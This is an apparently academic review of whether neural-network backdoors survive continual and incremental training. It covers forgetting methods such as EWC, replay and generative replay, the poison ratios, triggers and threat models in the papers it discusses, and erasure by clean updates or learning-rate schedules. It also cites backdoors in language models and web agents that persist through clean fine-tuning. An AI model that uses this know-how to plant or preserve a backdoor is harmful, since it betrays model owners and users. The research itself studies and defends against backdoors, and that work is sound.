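# Backdoor persistence in continually and incrementally trained models

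## Background on continual learning, forgetting and backdoors

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. When a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in an input, the model gives the output the attacker wants. On all other inputs it behaves normally. Early research on backdoors mostly treated a model as finished once its training ended, but owners usually keep updating deployed models by training them on fresh data, further tasks, or new classes to recognize. Whether a backdoor survives these updates is related to an older problem in machine learning, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier abilities when they train on something new.

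Continual learning, which many papers call incremental learning, means training one model on data that arrive in sequence, without retraining from scratch. For example, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, split CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images per task. A classifier might train first on airplanes and cars, then on birds and cats, by which point the airplanes and cars are no longer in the training data. The alternative is to retrain on all the data. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, report that practitioners in industry tend to do this from time to time, even though it takes a lot of computation.

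### Catastrophic forgetting and the three settings

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures the model's error on the current examples. Each step nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. During the second task the loss covers only birds and cats, so it doesn't penalize changes to the weights needed to tell airplanes from cars. After enough steps the classifier can no longer do the first task, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

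According to van de Ven and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made while learning a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. But experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed drastic forgetting, even after small amounts of new training. The same network can learn both the old and new tasks when their examples are mixed together, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

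Freezing all of a model's weights after the first task would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent the model from learning new tasks. This conflict between retaining old abilities (stability) and acquiring new ones (plasticity) is usually called the stability-plasticity dilemma. Average accuracy can hide which of the two a method has given up. For example, a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as a model with the scores reversed.

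How hard the problem is depends on what the classifier has to work out at test time. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three settings, which they write as functions from inputs X, task labels C and within-task answers Y:

- In task-incremental learning (X × C → Y), each test image comes with a label for its task. Given an image from the first task, the classifier only has to separate airplanes from cars.
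- In domain-incremental learning (X → Y), the answers stay the same while the inputs change. An example is recognizing the same objects first indoors and then outdoors. The CIFAR-10 classifier would keep two outputs throughout, and each new pair of classes would supply new pictures for those two outputs.
- In class-incremental learning (X → C × Y), the classifier must choose among all the classes so far, with no hint about the task. It has to tell a car from a cat although no stage of training showed it both.

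The same sequence of data can be much harder to learn in one continual-learning setting than in another. Van de Ven and colleagues trained a network with no protection against forgetting on Split MNIST, which presents the ten handwritten digits as five pairs, one after another. The network ended with 84% accuracy in the task-incremental setting, 60% in the domain-incremental setting and 20% in the class-incremental setting. A network that got only the last pair right would also score 20%. Training on all ten digits at once gave 98%.

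### How the methods limit forgetting

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) holds the old weights in place, some more firmly than others. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_i is its value at the end of the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. F_i is the Fisher importance of the weight, an estimate of how much the model's output depends on it, computed from squared gradients. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly when F_i is larger. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if its importance is 10, but only 0.0125 if its importance is 0.1. Training on the new task therefore mostly changes weights that the old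 task hardly used.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Learning task A gives a probability distribution over the weights, which becomes the prior for task B. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a real network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian centered on the old weights, which is narrower for weights with higher Fisher importance. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, which gives the formula its squared term. The approximation treats the weights as independent and is accurate only near the old solution.

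In tests on a series of MNIST tasks, each with its pixels shuffled differently, ordinary training wiped out what the network had learned of the earlier task. An equal penalty on every weight preserved much more of it but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task properly. EWC, which varies the penalty by weight, preserved the earlier task and still learned the next one. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found the same reduction in forgetting but slightly worse learning of new tasks.

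Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses a penalty similar to EWC's but estimates each weight's importance during training. At each step, it multiplies the change in a weight by the negative gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which approximates how much the change lowered the loss. It adds up these amounts over the task and divides the total by the sum of the weight's squared overall change and a small constant. Unlike EWC, SI does not need an extra pass over each task's data to compute importance.

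Learning without forgetting (LwF) constrains the model's outputs but not its weights. When the birds and cats arrive, a saved copy of the old classifier also processes them and produces probabilities for "airplane" and "car". The loss penalizes the new classifier for departing from these probabilities while it learns the new labels. Training one network on the outputs of another is called distillation. LwF needs no old images, but it constrains the model only on the new task's images. Clean pictures of birds contain no trigger, so the penalty does not directly preserve the model's response to the trigger.

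EWC, SI and LwF are the regularization-based methods. Context-dependent gating (XdG) instead switches off a different random subset of hidden units for each task, so that two tasks share only part of the network. XdG needs the task label to select the subset, so on its own it can be used only in the task-incremental setting.

Replay methods keep old data in circulation. Experience replay (ER) stores a few examples of each class and mixes them into later training. In the version that van de Ven and colleagues tested, the buffer held 100 random examples per class, and the weight on old data grew with the number of tasks: by the fifth task the new data accounted for a fifth of the loss and the replayed data for the rest. Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) stores the same examples but uses them only as a brake. It compares the gradient of the new task with the gradient on the stored examples,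 and if the two conflict it removes the conflicting component:

g* = g_new − (g_new · g_old / g_old · g_old) g_old

To a first approximation, the update then does not raise the loss on the stored examples. iCaRL also stores examples, and classifies a new image by comparing its internal features with the average features of each class's stored images.

Deep generative replay (DGR) trains a second network to generate images like those of the earlier tasks, instead of storing the originals. A copy of the old classifier labels the generated images. How well DGR prevents forgetting depends on the quality of these images.

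The table gives final accuracies, rounded to whole percentages, from the comparison by van de Ven and colleagues. Split CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of photographs, which arrive ten at a time.

| Method | Split CIFAR-100, task-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 61 | 18 | 8 | 20 |
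| EWC | 76 | 22 | 8 | 21 |
| SI | 75 | 23 | 8 | 21 |
| LwF | 79 | 29 | 26 | 22 |
| XdG | 70 | – | – | – |
| ER | 76 | 39 | 38 | 89 |
| A-GEM | 73 | 21 | 20 | 65 |
| iCaRL | – | – | 38 | 92 |
| DGR | 71 | 21 | 10 | 90 |
| All data at once | 79 | 47 | 50 | 98 |

EWC and SI do well when the task label is available but are close to useless in the class-incremental setting. On one benchmark in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020), SI's forgetting score was 98.9% in the class-incremental setting and 5.2% in the task-incremental one, while iCaRL with a buffer of 200 examples scored 11.7% and 0.3%. Because EWC hardly protects anything when new classes are added, a backdoor experiment that uses it there would provide little evidence about whether protection extends to triggers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues left the regularization-based methods out of their class-incremental tests in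 *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (2023) because of this weakness. DGR results need similar care, since the method works on digits but nearly fails on photographs.

### How a backdoor gets in

Suppose an attacker wants the CIFAR-10 classifier to label anything with a small black square in the corner as a car. The attacker takes some training images of other things, pastes in the square, and changes their labels to "car". The share of training examples altered is called the poison ratio. In their main tests, Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the first task's images, or 500 of 10,000 for CIFAR-10, using a black square of 4 × 4 pixels at the bottom right. The classifier learns both to label clean images correctly and to label images with the square as cars. These two rules seldom conflict because the square almost never appears by chance, so the classifier passes an ordinary accuracy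 test.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. If that output is "car", a sensible test leaves out pictures of real cars, because the model would label them "car" anyway. Some experiments count any wrong answer on a triggered image as a success. Zhong and colleagues do this because the attack they studied has no target class, so they report accuracy on triggered images, where low accuracy means that the attack worked. In a network that forgets, this figure is hard to interpret without the accuracy on clean images, because a classifier that has forgotten its first task mislabels that task's airplanes with or without a black square.

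Attackers also differ in what they can touch, and claims about persistence are hard to compare without knowing this.

The weakest attacker supplies some of the data for one period and has no other influence. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) call this one-shot poisoning, where a single batch of data contains altered examples and all later data is clean. Zhong and colleagues assume a similar attacker, who can access only the current task's training set and is limited to a poison ratio of at most 5%.

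In one of the two attacks that Guo and colleagues propose, the attacker controls the training of one task, changing its loss and adjusting chosen weights directly, while honest developers train all the other tasks. This could happen when a developer downloads a partly trained network and continues training it.

In the other threat model, the attacker supplies training code that the developer runs on private data the attacker never sees. During training, the code inserts triggers and alters the loss calculation. Because the same code runs for every task, a high attack success rate (ASR) after the fifth task is weak evidence that the model retained the backdoor from earlier tasks. The code may have been training the backdoor into the model during all five.

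The last kind of attacker supplies a complete pre-trained model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can train a language model freely before release but has no access to it afterwards and doesn't know what data or methods users will apply. The paper also assumes a difficult case for the attacker, in which the user first fine-tunes the model on clean examples of the targeted task and then on other subjects.

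### Two measures of survival

Li and colleagues introduced survivability, the number of updates after poisoning stops during which the ASR stays above a stated threshold. They set the threshold at 0.5. The persistence ratio is the ASR after later training divided by the ASR when the attacker implanted the backdoor. In one test by Cui and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean data reduced the ASR of a simple backdoor from 100% to 70%, a persistence ratio of 70%.

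The two measures can rank backdoors differently. Suppose one backdoor has an ASR of 100% when implanted, then 90%, 70% and 45% after three updates. Its survivability is 2, because its ASR falls below the threshold at the third update, and its persistence ratio is 45%. Another backdoor starts at 50% and stays there. Its persistence ratio is 100%, but its survivability is 0 because its ASR was never above the threshold.

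The persistence ratio doesn't show how well the attack worked initially, so it needs to be reported with the initial ASR. Survivability depends on what counts as an update, since a slight adjustment to rotated digits disturbs a model much less than a new task with new classes. It is also limited by the length of the experiment. Li and colleagues followed their models for 14 updates, so a score of 14 means the backdoor survived at least that many. Replay complicates measurement further because the poisoning effectively continues if the buffer holds a few images with the black square, even when all the new data are clean.

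Research on persistence therefore has to establish whether a backdoor fades when a model continues training on clean data, as the ability to recognize airplanes fades when the data contain only birds and cats, and whether the remedies for forgetting stop it from fading. They might, because EWC computes its importance scores from all of the old task's data, including any poisoned images, and a replay buffer filled at random may store some of those images. Zhong and colleagues describe this concern in terms of the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which plasticity lets a network learn a trigger quickly and stability then preserves what it learned. But a backdoor is learned from a small share of the data, and its trigger is absent from the clean data that follow, so it is unclear whether a method that preserves the recognition of airplanes also preserves the response to the black square.

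## The view that routine updates erase backdoors

If nothing in the training protects old knowledge, a backdoor should fade along with everything else the new data don't reinforce. An owner who kept updating a model on clean data would then remove backdoors without looking for them, and an attacker who poisoned a single batch would have only a limited time to use the backdoor. *Can Backdoor Attacks Survive Time-Varying Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) made an early case for this view with experiments on image classifiers. The 2023 revision, retitled *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, added a theory of why backdoors fade. Later experiments mostly confirm that simple triggers fade under clean training, but some backdoors in those experiments hardly fade at all, and some results conflict with the theory.

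### Why clean training should remove a backdoor

The theory treats training on poisoned data as minimizing a mixture of two losses:

L_mix(θ) = (1 − α) L_clean(θ) + α L_poison(θ)

Here α is the poison ratio, L_clean measures the error on clean examples and L_poison measures the error on altered ones. Li and colleagues assume that both losses are strongly convex, which means that each has a single lowest point and curves upward at no less than some fixed rate in every direction. A poisoned model ends training at θ_mix, the lowest point of the mixed loss, and a model that never saw the poison ends at θ_clean, the lowest point of the clean loss.

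Lemma 4.2 of the revision limits how far apart these two points can be. At θ_clean the clean loss is flat, so only the poisoned examples pull the weights away, and they make up only a share α of the total. As the weights move away, the curvature of the bowl pulls them back harder. Balancing the two forces gives a bound of this form:

‖θ_mix − θ_clean‖ ≤ αG / ((1 − α)μ_clean + αμ_poison)

The two μ terms are the minimum curvatures of the losses. G is the Lipschitz constant of the poison loss, which limits how fast that loss can change.

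Fine-tuning on clean data moves the weights from θ_mix toward θ_clean. Theorem 4.3 gives a number of training steps that is enough to bring them within a chosen tolerance of θ_clean. As an example, take both curvatures to be 1, G to be 10 and the tolerance to be 0.01. With a poison ratio of 10%, the two solutions are at most 0.1 × 10 = 1 apart, and 100 clean steps are enough. With a ratio of 1%, they are at most 0.1 apart, and 10 steps are enough. Once the weights are this close to θ_clean, the model should behave almost as if it had never been trained on the trigger. Under this theory, backdoors planted with less poison should be easier to erase.

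### How long the backdoors lasted

The theorem covers fine-tuning on new data similar to the original training data. In practice, owners update models because the data have changed, so Li and colleagues tested backdoors under drift. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on half of the training data and updated it with the other half, altering the images a little more each time, as if a camera were slowly tilting or its colours were changing with age.

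In the 2022 experiments, the images were rotated by a further 2 degrees at each of 14 updates, and each update made five passes over the new data. Without these updates, the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 47% as the rotation increased. The updates kept it at 83% or above. The attacker poisoned 5% of one batch, using a yellow square of 4 × 4 pixels as the trigger.

The revision used 15 updates, a 10% poison ratio and different drifts, rotating the MNIST digits by 4 degrees per update and shifting the hue of the CIFAR-10 images by 0.02. It also compared triggers that differ in visibility. BadNets pastes a small patch onto the image, Blend lays a faint pattern over the whole image, and WaNet warps it so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

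The table gives survivability at the 50% threshold in the 2022 experiments, measured in updates, with a maximum of 14. Each figure is an average over five runs. The attacker poisoned either the initial training data or the data for the first update.

| Dataset and poisoned batch | 1% poison | 5% poison | 20% poison | 5% poison, 16 × 16 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, initial training | 7.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 13.6 |
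| CIFAR-10, first update | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 12.2 |
| MNIST, initial training | 13.6 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| MNIST, first update | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 12.0 |

The CIFAR-10 results with the small trigger fit the view well. At the default settings, a backdoor planted during initial training lasted about five updates, and one planted during the first update lasted about two. Li and colleagues suggest that full training spreads the backdoor more widely through the network, which makes it harder for fine-tuning to remove.

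The MNIST results fit this view much less well. Updates did very little to erase a backdoor from the initial training, which stayed above 50% for nearly the whole experiment, even with the small trigger. Li and colleagues describe the MNIST results as highly consistent with those on CIFAR-10, which is true of the gap between the two ways of planting the backdoor but not of how well updates erased one planted in the initial training.

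Large triggers also lasted. A 16 × 16 pixel square, which covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, kept working for at least 12 updates on average in all four conditions. The figures for ordinary updates contradict the 2022 abstract's claim that one-shot backdoors don't survive more than a few updates even when the attacker greatly enlarges the trigger. However, anyone looking at the training images would see such a large square. Moving a small trigger from the top left corner to the centre of the image is less conspicuous and raised survivability from 1.4 updates to 5.4.

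The theorem predicts that a higher poison ratio makes a backdoor take longer to erase. This held on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisoned the first update, but when the attacker poisoned the initial training, raising the ratio from 1% to 20% cut survivability from 7.4 updates to 1.6. The theorem assumes that the poisoned model has reached the lowest point of the mixed loss. Full training fits this assumption better than a five-pass update does, so the prediction should have been more accurate for poisoned initial training. The runs varied a lot (at 10% poison the average was 3.0 updates and the standard deviation 3.2), but experiments on backdoor removal found a similar pattern. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), plain fine-tuning removed most backdoors planted with a ratio of 10% or more and failed on those planted with 5% or less. According to the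 paper, a small amount of poison leaves the backdoor entangled with the features the model uses for clean images, so fine-tuning can't easily change one without the other. The theorem measures only the distance between weights, which doesn't capture this entanglement.

Backdoors faded even without drift, but drift sped up the fading. A CIFAR-10 backdoor from the first update lasted 3.4 updates with no drift, 2.4 when the images rotated by 2 degrees per update, and 1.8 when they rotated by 6. The effect is clearer at a threshold of 25%, where a hue shift of 0.02 per update cut survivability from 9.6 updates to 1.8. Brightness shifts fit the pattern less well. At the 50% threshold, the backdoor lasted longer under the largest brightness shift (4.0 updates) than under none (3.6).

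### Learning rates as a defence

If updates erase backdoors, an owner might choose settings that erase them faster. Li and colleagues found that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered most. For a backdoor introduced in the first update, raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.1 cut survivability from 2.4 updates to 0.2. Increasing the number of training passes per update from five to 20 cut it only to 1.2.

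Their best strategy was a slanted triangular schedule, which raises the learning rate linearly from zero to a peak, then lowers it back to zero. With a peak of 0.5, the small CIFAR-10 trigger's success rate fell below 50% at the first update, whichever batch the attacker had poisoned. Even the 16 × 16 square lasted only one update on average. Accuracy on clean images was nearly the same as with the default settings. The large steps in the middle of the schedule probably move the weights away from the poisoned solution, and the smaller ones at the end let the model converge again.

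Routine updates don't erase backdoors in every model. *When the World Lies* (2026) tests an attack on a world model, a network that learns to predict an environment so that a controller can practise inside it. After clean fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001, a controller trained on the poisoned model scored 952 normally and 17 when the trigger appeared. At 0.003 the backdoor seemed to be gone, with scores of 648 and 670, but the same fine-tuning reduced an unpoisoned model's score from 957 to 156. A learning rate that removes a backdoor may also destroy abilities the owner wants to keep, so a test of this defence needs an unpoisoned model given the same update.

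At low learning rates, a backdoor can survive a lot of clean training. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies attacks on language models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. After 25 passes over clean data at learning rates of 0.00003 or less, the attack success rate was still 99% or 100%. At 0.0001 it fell to between 0% and 69%, depending on the weight decay, a setting that pulls all weights toward zero. Accuracy on clean inputs was at least 99% in every case, so an owner looking only at accuracy would have had no reason to choose the learning rate that weakened the backdoor.

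There is also a theoretical reason why a clean update may leave a backdoor intact. Let g_clean be the gradient of the clean loss, g_backdoor the gradient of the loss on triggered inputs, and η the learning rate. A small clean step changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

−η (g_backdoor · g_clean)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and training on clean data also strengthens the backdoor. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which presents an attack on models that match images with text, uses this to bound forgetting. When the gradients align and the learning rate is small enough, a clean fine-tuning step doesn't reduce the ASR. The bound covers only one step from a particular starting point, and the attacker has to create the alignment, so we can infer little from it about a simple pasted square. But it does mean that clean data alone don't guarantee erasure.

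### What happens when a little poison keeps arriving

The case for erasure assumes that the poisoning has stopped. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in the first update with 5% poison, then kept adding a much smaller amount. Adding 0.05% was enough to hold the attack success rate above 50% for all 14 later updates. If each update used the full second half of the CIFAR-10 training set, that is about a dozen images out of 25,000. The backdoor also lasted all 14 updates under the triangular schedule at 0.05%, but at 0.01% the schedule cut survivability from 8.4 updates to 0.4.

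An attacker who can't poison every update does worse. Li and colleagues also considered poisoning one update, skipping several and then poisoning again. This needs less poisoned data if the attacker accepts an attack success rate of 50%, but keeping the rate reliably above 75% required poisoning every update.

How the owner updates the model matters for the same reason. When Li and colleagues retrained the model from scratch on all the data collected, the attack success rate stayed at 100% because the poisoned images were still in the training set. Even retraining from scratch helps only if the owner leaves out the old poisoned data.

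An erased backdoor may also not be entirely gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that briefly retuning models on a few poisoned examples quickly restored backdoors that a defence had apparently removed. For two of the strongest defences, the ASR recovered to about 82% and 85% on average, while models that had never had a backdoor showed no comparable rise. These defences were dedicated removal methods, and nobody has shown that routine updates leave the same residue. If they do, that would help explain why a dozen images per update can maintain a backdoor.

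A survivability threshold can hide a weaker backdoor too. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports that after the attackers left such a system, the backdoor's success rate fell quickly while it was above 40%, but then lingered at lower levels for hundreds of rounds. In the most persistent case, it never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack. At a 50% threshold, this backdoor would count as gone early on, although it still worked about one time in five. The CIFAR-10 figures show the same problem on a smaller scale. At the default settings, a backdoor from the initial training lasted 4.8 updates at the 50% threshold and 9.6 at 25%.

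### Tests beyond the original setting

The weakest part of the theory is the assumption that the losses are strongly convex. In a deep network, many settings of the weights fit the clean data equally well. Some of these settings ignore a black square in the corner of an image, while others make the network label the image "car". A poisoned model that already labels clean images correctly has a clean loss close to its minimum, so the gradient is small and does little to move the weights to a setting without the backdoor.

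Li and colleagues answer this with experiments on deep networks with non-convex losses, where backdoors still faded. They repeated the CIFAR-10 tests on two larger architectures, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and saw the same downward trend, but the speed varied considerably. On ResNet-18, a backdoor from the first update had a survivability of zero at every poison ratio, while on DenseNet-121 it lasted up to 3.2 updates. They leave the reason for this difference to future work.

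Architecture made an even larger difference in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), where the attacker edits the weights directly. The defender fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models for 20 passes on about 500 clean images. The ASR fell from 93.5% to 40.3% on ResNet-18 but stayed above 99% on a simple convolutional network and a vision transformer. The defender used far less data than Li and colleagues used in one update, so these models might have lost the backdoor with more training. But all three architectures had the same amount of clean data, so the amount alone doesn't explain why the ASR fell so much further on ResNet-18.

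*Malice in Agentland* (2025) gives a counterexample closer to the theorem's conditions. The researchers took a language-model agent for web tasks, trained with 25% poisoned data, and fine-tuned it on a clean version of its original training distribution. The ASR was still 100% after thousands of clean examples. A second agent, for customer-service tasks, was trained with 50% poisoned data, and its ASR stayed above 90%. These ratios are much higher than most of those in the image experiments, and the theorem allows for more steps when there is more poison, so the result doesn't refute it. But the result does show that clean data from the original distribution may not be enough to remove a backdoor within a realistic amount of fine-tuning.

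Simple triggers have also faded in other settings, as the erasure view predicts. In an experiment in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious participants trained with the others for 400 rounds and then left. Two standard attacks, BadNets and Neurotoxin, gradually became less successful, but a trigger optimized for durability remained effective. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* reports that standard attacks also weaken substantially when a model learns a sequence of tasks with new classes. Cui and colleagues found that simple backdoors weakened in fine-tuned language models.

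The way the attacker introduces the poison also affects how fast a backdoor fades. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), continued pre-training on clean text slowly lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of backdoored language models. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data, even though nearly all triggered inputs had worked at the start, so a high initial ASR is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

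Clean data can also preserve a backdoor whose trigger resembles something in ordinary images. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) tests this by distilling a poisoned model into a new one, using only clean images. In the new model, the attack success rate dropped almost to zero for artificial triggers but stayed above 96% when the attacker built the backdoor on features already present in ordinary images. The experiment trained a new model rather than updating an old one, but the result is consistent with the idea that clean training erases behavior that the clean data don't activate.

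### Drift outside image classification

Li and colleagues' experiments used artificial, steady drift and only two image datasets, both of which they list as limitations. A later paper, *CatBack* (2025), poisons models that make predictions from tabular data, such as census records. To simulate drift, the researchers changed the values in a quarter of the columns, for all the test records and a quarter of the training records. They then retrained the models completely.

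The results depended almost entirely on the model. With TabNet, one of two neural networks designed for tables, the ASR was 19% on the census data and 24% on a dataset of forest types. With SAINT, the other network, it was 99% and 92%. The researchers still recommend scheduled retraining to remove triggers over time, although the SAINT results hardly support this.

It is also unclear whether the poisoned records remained in the data for retraining. If they did, SAINT behaved like Li and colleagues' retrained classifier, which kept its backdoor because its training data still contained the poison. If they didn't, the high ASR needs a different explanation, since a model retrained from scratch has no old weights to carry a backdoor. The drift was artificial, as in the image experiments, so the result doesn't show how backdoors behave when real data change.

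Salish and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, argue that replay and regularization make backdoors more persistent in drifting sensor networks. They trained a detector of network attacks with SI and measured how often triggered inputs fooled it at different poison ratios, but they didn't test persistence by following the backdoor through later clean updates. Their argument still points to a gap in the case for erasure, because Li and colleagues used plain fine-tuning on a fixed set of ten classes, with no replay and no penalty for changing old weights. Their models therefore had no protection against forgetting anything, including the backdoor.

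## The view that learners built to remember keep and spread backdoors

Several researchers argue that methods that protect a learner against forgetting, such as EWC and replay, also help an attacker. They claim that a backdoor lasts through later clean tasks because the learner keeps it along with its other old knowledge. They also claim that it spreads, so the trigger works even on images from tasks the attacker never poisoned. The earliest experiments tested only whether backdoors spread.

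### Poison in a later task, failure on an earlier one

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) made the argument about EWC in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*. They trained a small network on five MNIST tasks in sequence. Their attacker wanted the network to fail on the first task but left that task's training data alone, since a defender might look there. Instead, the attacker pasted a grey 3 × 3 square onto 1% of the images in later tasks and gave those images a false label. After training, the attacker put the same square on test images from the first task.

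On permuted MNIST, where each new task shuffles the pixels in its own fixed way, the attacker poisoned all four later tasks. Accuracy on the first task fell from 98% to 69% when half of its test images carried the square. The network still got 98% of the clean images right, so it must have got about 39% of the triggered ones right. When the attacker poisoned only the last task, the same calculation gives 85%, so the square usually had no effect. The paper nevertheless claims that poisoning a single task gives the attacker complete control.

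On split MNIST, with two digits per task, accuracy on triggered images was about 54% whether the attacker poisoned one, two or four tasks. On the clean half of the test, the network poisoned once scored 96% and the one poisoned four times scored 99%. That gap accounts for the slightly greater damage Umer and colleagues saw from poisoning only the last task, though they suggested that the square works better when it always goes with the same false label.

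Two later papers extended the attack to SI and to deep generative replay (DGR), using a trigger that people can't see. The trigger is a frame around the digit that raises the black pixels from 0 to 0.03. Umer and Polikar (2021) explain in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* why replay makes the attack harder. While the network trains on a poisoned later task, the generator keeps producing clean images of the first task, which reinforce the right answers. To overcome this, their attacker takes some images from the first task, adds the frame and a false label, and hides them in the training data for the later tasks.

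The 2021 experiments poisoned every task except the first. In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) poisoned only the last of five tasks, again at 1%. The table gives percent accuracy on the first task. In rotated MNIST, every task contains all ten digits, turned by an angle that differs between tasks.

| Data | Setting | Learner | No attack | Attack, with trigger |
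|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Domain-incremental | EWC | 88 | 10 |
| Rotated MNIST | Domain-incremental | SI | 88 | 14 |
| Rotated MNIST | Domain-incremental | DGR | 95 | 11 |
| Rotated MNIST | Class-incremental | DGR | 73 | 8 |
| Split MNIST | Class-incremental | DGR | 84 | 43 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Domain-incremental | DGR | 81 | 40 |

The attacker's chosen label was zero, so the zeros in the test carried no trigger. On the rotated digits, an attack that worked every time would therefore leave an accuracy of about 10%. DGR's accuracy in the class-incremental setting fell from 73% to 8%, slightly below that level, because the network also misread some of the zeros. Its accuracy on the other four tasks changed by no more than five points.

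The fall from 73% to 8% is weaker evidence of spreading than it seems, because the poisoned images came from the first task, so the network learned the backdoor on the same kind of image that the attacker used at test time. EWC's fall from 88% to 10% is better evidence because the poisoned images came from the last task. Poisoning the last task may have had so little effect on EWC on permuted MNIST because shuffled digits from different tasks share almost nothing, whereas rotated digits look much the same in every task. But the two experiments also used different triggers and settings, so similarity between tasks is only a likely explanation.

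In all three papers, poisoning continues until the end of training. No clean task follows, so the network never has a chance to forget the backdoor. The 2020 paper states that the model won't forget the misinformation over time, but its experiments don't test this.

### Eleven learners and a checkerboard

Zhong and colleagues did test it, in the broadest study of this kind. Their 11 learners were XdG, EWC, online EWC, SI, LwF, ER, A-GEM, iCaRL, DGR and two relatives of DGR. They ran each learner only in the settings that suit it. For the main experiments, they used permuted MNIST with ten tasks and repeated every run three times.

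The trigger was a 6 × 6 checkerboard in the upper left corner. The attacker added it to 5% of the images in either the first task or the last and labelled those images as that task's first class. When the attacker poisoned the first task, the learner then trained on nine clean tasks.

In the domain- and class-incremental settings, accuracy on triggered images from the poisoned task fell almost to zero for every learner. The checkerboard trigger also caused errors on tasks that the attacker hadn't touched, but the number of errors depended on whether those tasks came before or after the poisoned one. Poisoning the first task brought DGR's accuracy on triggered images from all the later tasks close to zero, while poisoning the last task reduced its accuracy on those from earlier tasks by only about 30%.

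Zhong and colleagues explain the difference as a competition between the trigger and the ordinary features of an image. Suppose the attacker poisons the last task. The network has already learned to recognize the digits in the first nine tasks, and its protection against forgetting preserves that knowledge. When the network is given a triggered image from the third task, the image's ordinary features still favour the right answer and often outweigh the trigger.

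If the attacker poisons the first task, the network learns the checkerboard before it learns the later tasks. The checkerboard predicts its label perfectly and is easier to detect than a digit, so the network comes to rely on it heavily. The protection then preserves this response while the network learns new digits. These digits never appear with a checkerboard during training, so the network isn't taught to weigh their features above the trigger. The explanation fits the results, but the study didn't measure how much weight the network gave to the checkerboard or to the digit features.

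The direction may matter less when training runs in a cycle. Zhong and colleagues consider hospitals that take turns training a shared model, each on its own private data. If the model goes around more than once, every hospital at some point trains it after the poisoned one has.

Permuted MNIST probably makes it easy for a backdoor to spread to later tasks, because the digits look like a different kind of noise in each task while the checkerboard keeps the same pattern and position. The study also didn't test a learner without protection against forgetting alongside the other 11, so we can't tell how much of the backdoor's survival was due to that protection. In the earlier drift experiments, MNIST backdoors from the initial training lasted for nearly all 14 updates under plain fine-tuning, though shuffling the pixels is a much bigger change than turning the digits by a few degrees.

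### How a generator copies the trigger

Replay by generated images gives a backdoor another way to spread, because DGR's generator learns to imitate the poisoned images too. Zhong and colleagues poisoned the first task of split MNIST, which contains only zeros and ones, and looked at the images the generator produced during the third task. The checkerboard appeared on some of the zeros and ones, and also on some of the twos and threes from the second task, although that task's training data were clean.

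The generator had evidently learned the checkerboard separately from the digit, so it could add the checkerboard to the corner of any image. If the old classifier that labels the generated images has the backdoor, it gives a two with a checkerboard the attacker's label. This creates a poisoned example of a class the attacker never touched, so the learner keeps poisoning its own training data after the attacker has gone. Zhong and colleagues show this with sample images but don't count how many carried the trigger. DGR also works badly on photographs, so a generator might not reproduce a small trigger as faithfully there.

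XdG resisted the attack much better than the other learners in the task-incremental setting. Because it uses a different part of the network for each task, the units that respond to the checkerboard in the poisoned task are mostly inactive in the others. The parts overlap a little, so the backdoor can still spread to some extent. EWC and DGR also had a separate output layer for each task, but each used the same hidden units for all tasks, and the checkerboard still did a lot of damage across tasks.

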